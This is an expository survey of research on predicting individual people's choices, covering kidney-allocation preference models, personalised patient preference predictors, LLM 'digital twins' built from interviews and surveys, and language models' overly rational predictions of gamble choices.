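People sometimes change their answer when they see the same pair of patients again, which limits how high all these scores can go. To measure how often this happens, Boerstler and colleagues had people judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions, with six repeated pairs hidden among the 60. In their main study, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

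On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three divisive pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The average over all six pairs was 93%. If the random pairs in McElfresh's data contain a similar mix of easy and hard cases, the personal neural network's 82% is about 11 points below the best possible score.

The averages hide large differences between people. On each divisive pair, at least 15 people never changed their answer, while a few chose each patient about half the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one of these pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly by their own apparent priorities. Some may have been indifferent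 between the patients, in which case giving different answers on different days would be consistent. An option to flip a coin would let them express that indifference.

People also change their moral views by thinking about them. Two participants in interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count after being asked for their reasons. Another came to care about a patient's future working hours, as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A predictor trained on these participants' earlier answers would have learned views they later changed.

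Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. The researchers found this gap surprisingly small. But part of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers repeated the test with invented answers that followed a fixed rule, the models still agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs. The models used to compare different people were fitted to more answers, from all of each person's sessions, so the gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Both studies were small and drew mainly on Americans who had nothing at stake.

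### Learning from text instead of numbers

Predicting someone's answers to written dilemmas has proved harder. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI 2026, Deng, Wang and colleagues had 200 people each give yes-or-no answers to 300 everyday dilemmas. They trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on 120 people's answers, then made a copy for each person and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers. The personal copies predicted 63.4% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 60.2% for the group model. They did better than the group model only on the most divisive dilemmas, and slightly worse on the rest.

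Deng and colleagues then looked for dilemmas on which two people's copies gave opposite predictions, and put these dilemmas to the two people. They disagreed 43% of the time, compared with 37% on dilemmas picked with an untrained model. When they disagreed, each took the predicted side 77% of the time, compared with 48% on the dilemmas picked with the untrained model. Deng and colleagues present this as evidence that such models can manipulate people's moral choices, but they used the models to choose which questions to ask, not to change people's answers. The figures imply a modest accuracy of about 62%, since exactly one of the two copies was right whenever both people gave the same answer.

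Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, found a larger benefit from knowing who is answering, but on a different task. Twenty-three trained annotators had labelled 35,108 tweets for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), marking each as upheld, violated or absent. The researchers added an "annotator layer" to BERT, which adjusts its output according to who is labelling. The simpler version adds three numbers per annotator, one for each label:

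adjusted scores = scores from the text + this annotator's leanings

The fuller version gives each annotator a separate set of weights for reading the text, so the model can represent two people reacting to different features of the same tweet. Ren and colleagues scored the models with macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses and counts rare labels as much as common ones. The score rose from 62.6 without the layer to 66.8 with the simple version and 72.8 with the fuller version.

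The first part of that gain probably has little to do with moral outlook. Replacing the learned leanings with a count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well, so the simple version may mostly capture how readily someone applies a label. The further gain of six points is better evidence of individual perspectives, but it took roughly 5,000 labelled tweets per annotator, and the method can't be used for someone who hasn't labelled any.

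| Task | Data per person | Same prediction for everyone | Personal prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney choices, small neural network | 20 choices | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| Everyday dilemmas, BERT | about 200 answers | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Moral labels for tweets, BERT | about 5,000 tweets | 62.6 (F1) | 72.8 (F1) |

The rows use different measures and tasks, so only the gains within each row are comparable. These gains suggest that a few choices between well-defined options can reveal as much about someone as hundreds of answers to loosely related questions.

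### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The most serious proposed use for such predictions is in hospitals. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue, and she left no instructions. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave none, and the instructions that do exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

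When a patient cannot decide, the law or medical ethics in many countries requires a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the ethical claim that this is what should happen. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, surrogates predict the patient's choice only slightly better than chance, and many find the responsibility distressing.

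An older proposal would predict a patient's choice from population data. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal version of 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments, then predicting what a patient would choose from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics replied that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy even if the prediction is right. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations among people of the same age or race.

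Earp and colleagues propose a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires about treatment and specially designed choice experiments, perhaps presented as a game. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made (for example, how much say their family should have), and how certain they would be about both. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding even if most women of her age wouldn't.

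One journal alone published fifteen commentaries on the proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objections into four groups: the technology won't work, it threatens privacy, its benefits don't justify its costs and risks, and it could damage family relationships.

One technical objection is that models change their answers when someone rewords the question. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that people do too and that combining answers to several wordings can reduce the problem. The kidney study gives the critics some support, since a change as small as hiding earlier answers reversed some models' priorities. Another objection is that a model can't understand a patient's reasons as a relative can. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and concede that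 a P4 probably wouldn't understand the reasons if that requires grasping them consciously.

To protect privacy, the 2024 proposal calls for the patient's permission in advance or, failing that, the surrogate's. It also calls for honoring requests to leave out material, such as old posts that no longer reflect the person's views. A surrogate's permission is the weaker safeguard, because a patient might not have wanted a relative to hand over private emails for any purpose.

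Validation is the hardest problem, because nobody can ask S whether the prediction is right. If she died after doctors stopped treatment, nobody would find out, and if she recovered, the experience might have changed her views. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that it applies equally to a relative's guess. They recommend giving hypothetical cases to people who can still decide for themselves, then comparing their answers with predictions from relatives and from the model.

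Starke, Jox and colleagues, two of whom had been among the P4's critics, built a similar prototype with somewhat different machine-learning methods and reported the results in the medical journal *NEJM AI*. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Earp and colleagues find this and results from digital twins in other areas encouraging. But their own version, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's writing, was still unfinished in April 2026. Much of the original evidence for it came from models trained to imitate particular philosophers' writing, and a model can reproduce someone's style without being able to predict their treatment choices, such as whether they would want tube feeding.

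The kidney results suggest starting with the choice experiments rather than the emails. A simple program needed only twenty of a person's direct choices to predict their other choices fairly well, and such a program is easy to inspect. It would be least reliable when the options were close, as they may well be in many of the cases that families and doctors argue about.

Two of the commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well. The person could then correct and sign it, which would avoid part of the validation problem.

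## Digital twins: predicting one person's answers from a long survey

A *digital twin* is a language model that has extensive data about one real person and answers new questions as that person. The data may be a life story or a long questionnaire, and the new questions can be about almost anything, whereas the programs that predicted kidney choices learned from other kidney choices. Companies already sell simulated respondents to market researchers, so it matters how closely twins resemble the people they represent.

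### What "85% as accurate" means

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known twins for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their childhood, family, work and views on public issues such as policing. To question a twin, the researchers put the person's whole interview transcript (6,491 words on average) into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

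The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which the people answered twice, two weeks apart. The twins matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, hence the claim that the twins were "85% as accurate" as people repeating their own answers. The twins were wrong on almost a third of the questions, so 85% is not their raw accuracy.

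Much of that accuracy didn't depend on the interviews. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, or about 58% before the division, so the interview added about 11 percentage points. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the score only from 0.85 to 0.79.

The study didn't report how well a program would score if it gave everyone the most popular answer to each question. Such a program can score well without using any information about the person.

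### Nineteen new studies

The interview transcripts are private, so other researchers could not easily check the result. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took almost two and a half hours per person in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on bias. The last round repeated 88 questions, so researchers can also measure how much people's answers change.

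Toubia and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 83%. The twins scored about 72% on average, while people scored 81.7% when they answered the same questions again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, with each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in the prompt. The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives. The correlations are calculated across people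 for each outcome, then averaged.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

(The correlation isn't zero when the model knows nothing because some people saw different versions of a question.)

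The extra survey answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points over demographics alone, which was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, but at 0.20 it is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

The twins' averages weren't reliable either, differing significantly from people's averages on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculated that averaging all the twins' answers came about as close to the true average as surveying ten people would.

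### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* Twins with the full record differed from twins with only demographic facts by 13% of the scale on average, but from the actual people by 25%. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average "woman" rather than as an individual woman.
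- *Representation bias.* The twins were more accurate for some groups than for others, such as people with more education.
- *Ideological bias.* The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did.
- *Hyper-rationality.* On questions with a correct answer, for example about marketplace fees, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge that people didn't have.

The last distortion has an exception. In a new experiment, the twins didn't show the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. But they showed it strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

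The evidence for stereotyping is a little weaker than it looks. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again, their answers changed by 18% of the scale on average, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's. Two versions of the same model can agree more closely just because their answers are less noisy.

Park and colleagues tested for the same distortions in a 2026 revision of their paper, this time using Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only demographic facts matched the answers of a generic simulation 75% of the time and those of the real person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and the person's other survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. People matched their own answers 80% of the time. The added information also raised the spread of the twins' answers from 70% to 87% of the human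 spread.

These results are much better than those of the mega-study, but the tests were different. Park and colleagues removed some of a person's answers from the General Social Survey, gave the model the rest, and asked it to predict the missing ones. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, often in newly designed experiments. Park and two co-authors have a commercial interest in the result because they are founders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although the original study predates the company.

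### Splitting an answer into its parts

The mega-study's twins could reach 75% accuracy while barely distinguishing between people, because most answers are fairly close to the item's average. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy comes from this. To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose Marta, Ben and Chloe rate how wrong three acts are, from 0 to 100, and rate them again a week later.

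| | Jumping a queue | Missing a promised dinner | Reading a partner's messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 55, then 45 | 35, then 45 | 85, then 85 |
| Ben | 20, then 30 | 50, then 50 | 60, then 50 |
| Chloe | 15, then 15 | 35, then 25 | 35, then 45 |
| Item average, both weeks | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Marta's first rating of queue-jumping is 25 points above the item average of 30. That difference is her *individual deviation*, and it has three parts:

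answer = item average + general tendency + question-specific part + noise

Marta is a harsh judge overall. Her ratings average 15 points above the item averages across all three acts, so her general tendency is +15. Her two ratings of queue-jumping average 50, compared with the 45 expected from the item average and her general tendency (30 + 15). The extra 5 points are specific to queue-jumping. The remaining 5 points of her first rating had disappeared by the second week, so they count as noise. The next table splits all nine first-week ratings in the same order.

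| | Jumping a queue | Missing a promised dinner | Reading a partner's messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 30 + 15 + 5 + 5 = 55 | 40 + 15 − 15 − 5 = 35 | 60 + 15 + 10 + 0 = 85 |
| Ben | 30 + 0 − 5 − 5 = 20 | 40 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 50 | 60 + 0 − 5 + 5 = 60 |
| Chloe | 30 − 15 + 0 + 0 = 15 | 40 − 15 + 5 + 5 = 35 | 60 − 15 − 5 − 5 = 35 |

(Two real answers are too few to separate one person's noise from their stable views this neatly. Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part statistically, from thousands of people.)

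A program that predicts the item average for everyone would miss these nine ratings by 13 points on average. On the mega-study's measure that is an accuracy of 87%, from a program that can't tell Marta from Chloe. To remove this free credit, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item average from both the answer and the prediction, then square the correlation between what remains:

share of deviations explained = [correlation of (answer − item average) with (prediction − item average)]²

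Across 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart, noise made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations. The other 61.2% was stable, which is the test–retest ceiling. Of that, 6.4 points came from a person's general tendency and 54.8 points were specific to the question. Most of the stable variance is therefore more like Marta's leniency about missed dinners than her overall harshness.

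However, the balance depends on the survey's questions. The general tendency accounted for 18.9% of the variance on ten questions about support for government policies, and 2.6% on 29 questions from various other tasks. If all the questions were about how wrong an act is, as in the invented example, general harshness might well account for more of the variance than the general tendency does overall.

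The Twin-2K-500 digital twins captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 88% of the general tendency and 58% of the question-specific part.

### The item average against the model

Ahn and colleagues took predictions that earlier studies had released or generated their own with a released model. They scored these predictions and compared them with the item average, which they always calculated from other participants' answers. Besides the two sets of twins, they used a 2016 American election survey and SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments.

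| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item average's accuracy | Deviations explained by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

(The mega-study's figure is slightly higher than before because Ahn and colleagues used its best-performing setting and 133 of the questions.)

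The item average was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers, while the twins reached 89.0%. So a figure like "85% as accurate" isn't enough to show that a model's predictions reflect anything specific to the individual.

The twins' predictions contained a small amount of real information about the individuals. Matched to the correct people, the mega-study's predictions explained 4.4% of the deviations. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other people 10,000 times, that share never rose above 0.04%.

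A model can answer a question that nobody has answered yet, while calculating an item average requires asking people first, so one could object that the comparison is unfair. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) left a similar baseline out of *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* for this reason, according to Ahn and colleagues. A prediction almost as good as the item average would be valuable to a researcher with no human answers. But this usefulness doesn't support the claim that the model is simulating a particular person, which is what the word "twin" implies.

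### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Prompting may be a poor way to teach a model about people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset for training models directly. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, along with their demographic details. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 170 of the experiments and held out the other 40.

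On the held-out experiments, the best model's answer distributions were 26% closer to the human ones than before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Training on some versions of an experiment also improved predictions for its other versions by 71%.

Kolluri and colleagues consider these distributions more important than individual accuracy. Their models get only demographic facts, and two people with the same age, income and politics can answer differently, so individual accuracy can never be very high. Experiments also usually compare groups. To estimate whether a news story makes readers more worried, a psychologist needs the right distribution of worry with and without the story, but doesn't need to predict each reader's answer.

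Ahn and colleagues' results for individuals depend heavily on whether the model was trained on the experiment. A version trained to give people's actual answers explained 7.6% of deviations in the experiments it was trained on, but only 0.7% in held-out ones. Another version, trained on pairs of one correct answer and one from a different person, explained 3.7% and 1.8% respectively. GPT-4o-mini without any of this training also explained 1.8% in the held-out experiments.

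Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the original survey, then tested it on the new studies. The spread of the model's answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the variation had less to do with the actual people. The question-specific part that the model captured fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this part from 5.7 points to 0.5.

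The mega-study's fine-tuned model also got worse at predicting item averages, with its average error rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points. Two other versions got only slightly worse, so part of this decline may be specific to one setup.

Fine-tuning worked better in the revised study by Park and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on participants' answers, including answers to the personality questions it later had to predict. When the model was given a person's interview and survey data, the personality scores it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.84, about as well as Claude Opus 5.5's did without such training (0.86). Its answers were also less distorted than Claude's. The training may help most when it includes other people's answers to the same questions, which the mega-study's model didn't have.

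### Is the information missing or unused?

A twin could fail because the person's record lacks the relevant facts, or because the model fails to use them correctly. For example, Marta's record might not mention dinners. Or it might mention that she often works late, but the model might not use this to predict her leniency.

Ahn and colleagues looked into this with ridge regression, a much simpler method that predicts an answer by adding up facts about the person, each multiplied by a weight, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. For every question, they fitted the weights to four-fifths of the participants and predicted the answers of the rest. Using the same records as the twins, the regression explained 9.0% of deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models.

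The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much useful information as the models extracted. But the regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same question, which could show that, say, anxious people give higher ratings. The models had to infer which facts mattered without any answers to that question.

Peng and colleagues estimated the size of that advantage by training XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on different numbers of participants' answers. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins needed none. But even with 650 people's answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Squaring 0.29 gives about 8%, close to the share of variance the ridge regression explained.

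Both explanations seem partly right, but missing information is probably the larger problem. In Twin-2K-500, the regression reached only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling. A better method might find more in the records, although XGBoost, which can detect more complicated patterns than ridge regression, did no better in the mega-study.

Interviews also leave many survey questions unanswered. In the revised study, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 200 people's interview transcripts for answers to the survey questions. The transcripts stated the answer to about 10% of the questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another 40%. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on how people in general answer.

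If the main problem is missing information, finding the parts of a person's record that bear on the question should help. Jia and colleagues tried this with a long-running Dutch survey, predicting people's 2023 answers from their earlier ones. GPT-5.4 predicted the exact answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, and 50.7% with their background. A written summary of their earlier answers raised this to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions raised it to 53.1%. The best result among the three models tested was 53.6%. The gains were small, perhaps because even the closest earlier answer was often about something else.

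### Ranking people and predicting policy views

Some uses only require ranking people, not predicting their exact answers. A campaign may want to know who is most likely to support a policy, and a psychologist may want to interview the people with the most unusual views. Despite their criticism, Peng and colleagues see more promise for twins in these uses.

They give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full survey record might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the full-record twins get the order right. In one of the 19 studies, using the full record raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers to this question from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy barely changed (from 89%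 to 91%).

Most outcomes were predicted less accurately than this one. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.56 put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 69% of the time. At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.20, that falls to about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions this weak could still help a campaign choose whom to contact from a list of thousands, but they are too unreliable for decisions about one person.

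Results on policy questions give the defenders more support. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the twins captured a question-specific part that made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On the 29 questions from other tasks, they captured only 0.4%, although the stable question-specific part of people's answers was nearly as large as on the policy questions. The twins were also poor at predicting people's estimates of public support for each policy (1.5%).

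This is probably because the records include party and ideology, which are closely related to policy views. The pattern was similar in the election survey, where GPT-3 explained 21% of the deviations on ideology and 19% on party identification, but almost none on patriotism.

Peng and colleagues, however, found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. The two results may be compatible, because the mega-study's political outcomes included less direct questions, such as what people think of someone who donates to both parties. Knowing someone's party helps much less in predicting their answer to that than in predicting their view of a well-known policy.

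In Park and colleagues' revised study, twins also clearly beat the average at predicting personality scores. Twins with interviews and survey answers had an error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65 for predicting the average score for everyone and 0.30 for people who took the test again. Each personality score combines eight to ten questions, so the question-specific parts and the noise probably partly cancel out, leaving the general tendency that twins capture best.

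But the same twins were only about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone on five games in which people decided whether to share, trust or cooperate, with real money at stake. These games are the closest thing in the study to moral decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average gave an error of 0.28, and all the prompted simulations had errors between 0.27 and 0.29. Correlations seemed to fall when the twins had more information about the person, from 0.56 with demographic facts alone to between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews or survey answers. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

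None of these datasets is mainly about moral judgement. In the mega-study, correlations were higher than average on questions about conflict and helping others, but lower on questions where one answer would make a person look better, apparently because the twins tended to choose that answer. Many moral questions fall into both groups, so the results don't clearly indicate how well twins would predict moral judgements.

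## Choices between gambles: whether models expect people to be rational

Peng and colleagues' digital twins tended to be more rational than the people they represented. Choices between gambles have no moral content, but they make this kind of error easy to measure, because anyone can calculate which gamble pays more on average.

### Expected value and a choice that defies it

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payout over many plays. To find it, multiply each possible payoff x by its probability p and add up the results:

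V = Σ x × p

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200), but 80% of them took the certain 3,000.

A dislike of risk could explain this preference on its own, but expected utility theory can't explain it together with the choice most people made in a second problem. The theory replaces each payoff x with its subjective worth, u(x). Someone who gets little extra satisfaction from the fourth thousand should take the certain 3,000, because for them u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), if winning nothing has a worth of zero. In the second problem, Kahneman and Tversky offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. These are the original probabilities divided by four, and dividing both sides of the inequality by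 four doesn't change which is larger. Anyone who preferred the certain 3,000 should therefore prefer the 25% chance of 3,000, yet 65% of people chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, people also weigh probabilities subjectively, so a fall from certainty to 80% matters more to them than a fall from 25% to 20%. They give losses more weight than equal gains. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results held for 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

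### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Until recently, the largest dataset of choices between gambles covered fewer than 300 pairs. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) introduced a much larger dataset, choices13k, and analysed 9,831 of its pairs. The dataset records the share of people who chose each gamble in a pair.

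The researchers used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, for example, a network could learn any function u(x) but had to combine it with the stated probabilities in the usual way. They then tested how often each theory predicted the majority's choice on new pairs:

- expected utility: 81.4%
- prospect theory, with subjective probabilities: 82.3%
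- a network with no theory, which saw both gambles at once: 84.8%

Letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered reduced the size of the errors the most. A simpler model that switched between two ways of valuing money and two ways of treating probability did almost as well as the unrestricted network, at 84.2%. One way of treating probability was accurate, and the other exaggerated small chances. People may therefore be close to rational about probability on some pairs of gambles and far from it on others.

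### What models predict people will choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used choices13k to test five models from early 2024 in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They described each pair of gambles as two gambling machines and asked the models which one a person would choose. They either required an immediate answer or told the model to think step by step first. The table shows how closely the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with always choosing the higher expected value.

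| | People, immediate answer | People, step by step | Expected value, immediate answer | Expected value, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. Step-by-step reasoning brought the predictions slightly closer to people's choices but far closer to expected value. The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble for about 97% of pairs when it reasoned first. The majority of people chose that gamble for about 74% of pairs, so GPT-4o could have predicted the majority's choice for at most about 77%, which is fewer than the best version of expected utility theory predicted.

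The predictions were also too confident. A model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error was about 40 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that predicting an even split for every pair would have given an error of about 22 points. Asking for percentages helped a little, but GPT-4-Turbo's error was still 35 points, and its answers still correlated with expected value at 0.85.

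Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually predicted that people would choose roughly rationally, but sometimes treated every outcome as equally likely.

The models may appear to expect people to be rational partly because the prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally will calculate expected values. The prompt also explained that the person would receive 10% of the machine's payout as a bonus, or nothing if the payout was negative, so the person could not lose money. A machine that pays or takes $100 with equal probability has an expected value of zero but an expected bonus of $5, compared with $1 from a machine that always pays $10. Some choices that count as irrational here may therefore have been sensible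 ways to earn a bonus.

GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions hardly changed when the researchers specified the person's age and gender. But when they asked what a monkey would choose, the predictions became less rational and correlated better with actual human choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles). GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational behaviour, but didn't do so by default for people.

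### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which the model is given a person's choice and has to infer their preferences. If someone picks a bag containing one black sweet over a bag containing four sweets of other colours, that is good evidence that they like black sweets. But if the bag with the black sweet was the only one on offer, taking it is no evidence of what they like.

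Psychologists often model such inferences by assuming that the person is roughly rational. If U is the total worth of the sweets in a bag, the probability of choosing bag j is:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

Suppose the other four sweets are worth 1 each. The person will choose the black sweet over the other four together only 12% of the time if it is worth 2, but 73% of the time if it is worth 5. Seeing this choice should therefore make an observer's odds that the black sweet is worth 5 rather than 2 about six times higher.

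In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated with those of a rational model at 0.98. Liu and colleagues had language models compare the same choices two at a time. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. When the bags held electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

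GPT-4o's agreement with the human rankings doesn't make up for the poor predictions about gambles. The rankings record what observers infer about someone else, and observers tend to assume that the other person is rational. GPT-4o agreed with them because it made the same assumption. Nobody checked either set of inferences against what a real chooser liked. An observer who sees someone take the certain 3,000 pounds, and assumes that their preferences are consistent, will expect them to prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 as well. That prediction will often be wrong, and so will a model that agrees with it.

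The shared assumption may also explain why simulated people seem believable. People asked to judge whether a simulated person behaves realistically may not notice that it is too rational. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest training one model to match people's expectations and another to match their behaviour. An assistant that must interpret what a user wants may well need the first kind.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict other people's choices between gambles, so it isn't clear whether the models did worse than human forecasters would. They cite a 2006 study in which people underestimated how strongly risk would affect others, so human forecasters may make a milder version of the same mistake.

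### Training models to predict gambles

Fine-tuning on human choices largely fixes the predictions. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 13,102 problems from choices13k and tested it on another 1,462. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

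For each problem, the model wrote 12 explanations, each ending in a prediction. If p is the share of people who chose option B and o is the predicted share, the main part of the reward was:

reward = 1 − |o − p|

If 71% of people chose B, a prediction of 65% earned 0.94 and a prediction of 40% earned 0.69. Training then favoured whatever the model had written in answers that scored above the average of the 12, with no feedback on which explanation was right.

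| | Typical error on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen before training | 26 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 12 points |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 12 points |
| Prospect theory with a neural network | 14 points |
| Peterson's mixture of theories | 11 points |

(These are root-mean-square errors, calculated from the published squared errors.)

A third method, taken from Centaur (the Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments), did about as well as the other two. All three language models beat the version of prospect theory they were compared with, but not Peterson's much smaller model, which works directly from the payoffs and probabilities.

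Reinforcement learning has the advantage that the model also gives reasons. To test whether these reasons affected its predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final number from each explanation and had the other version of Qwen, trained or untrained, fill it in. The untrained model's error fell from 26 points to 15 when it used the trained model's explanations, and the trained model's error rose to 26 when it used the untrained model's. The explanations therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, also preferred the trained model's explanations, though only in 61.5% of comparisons.

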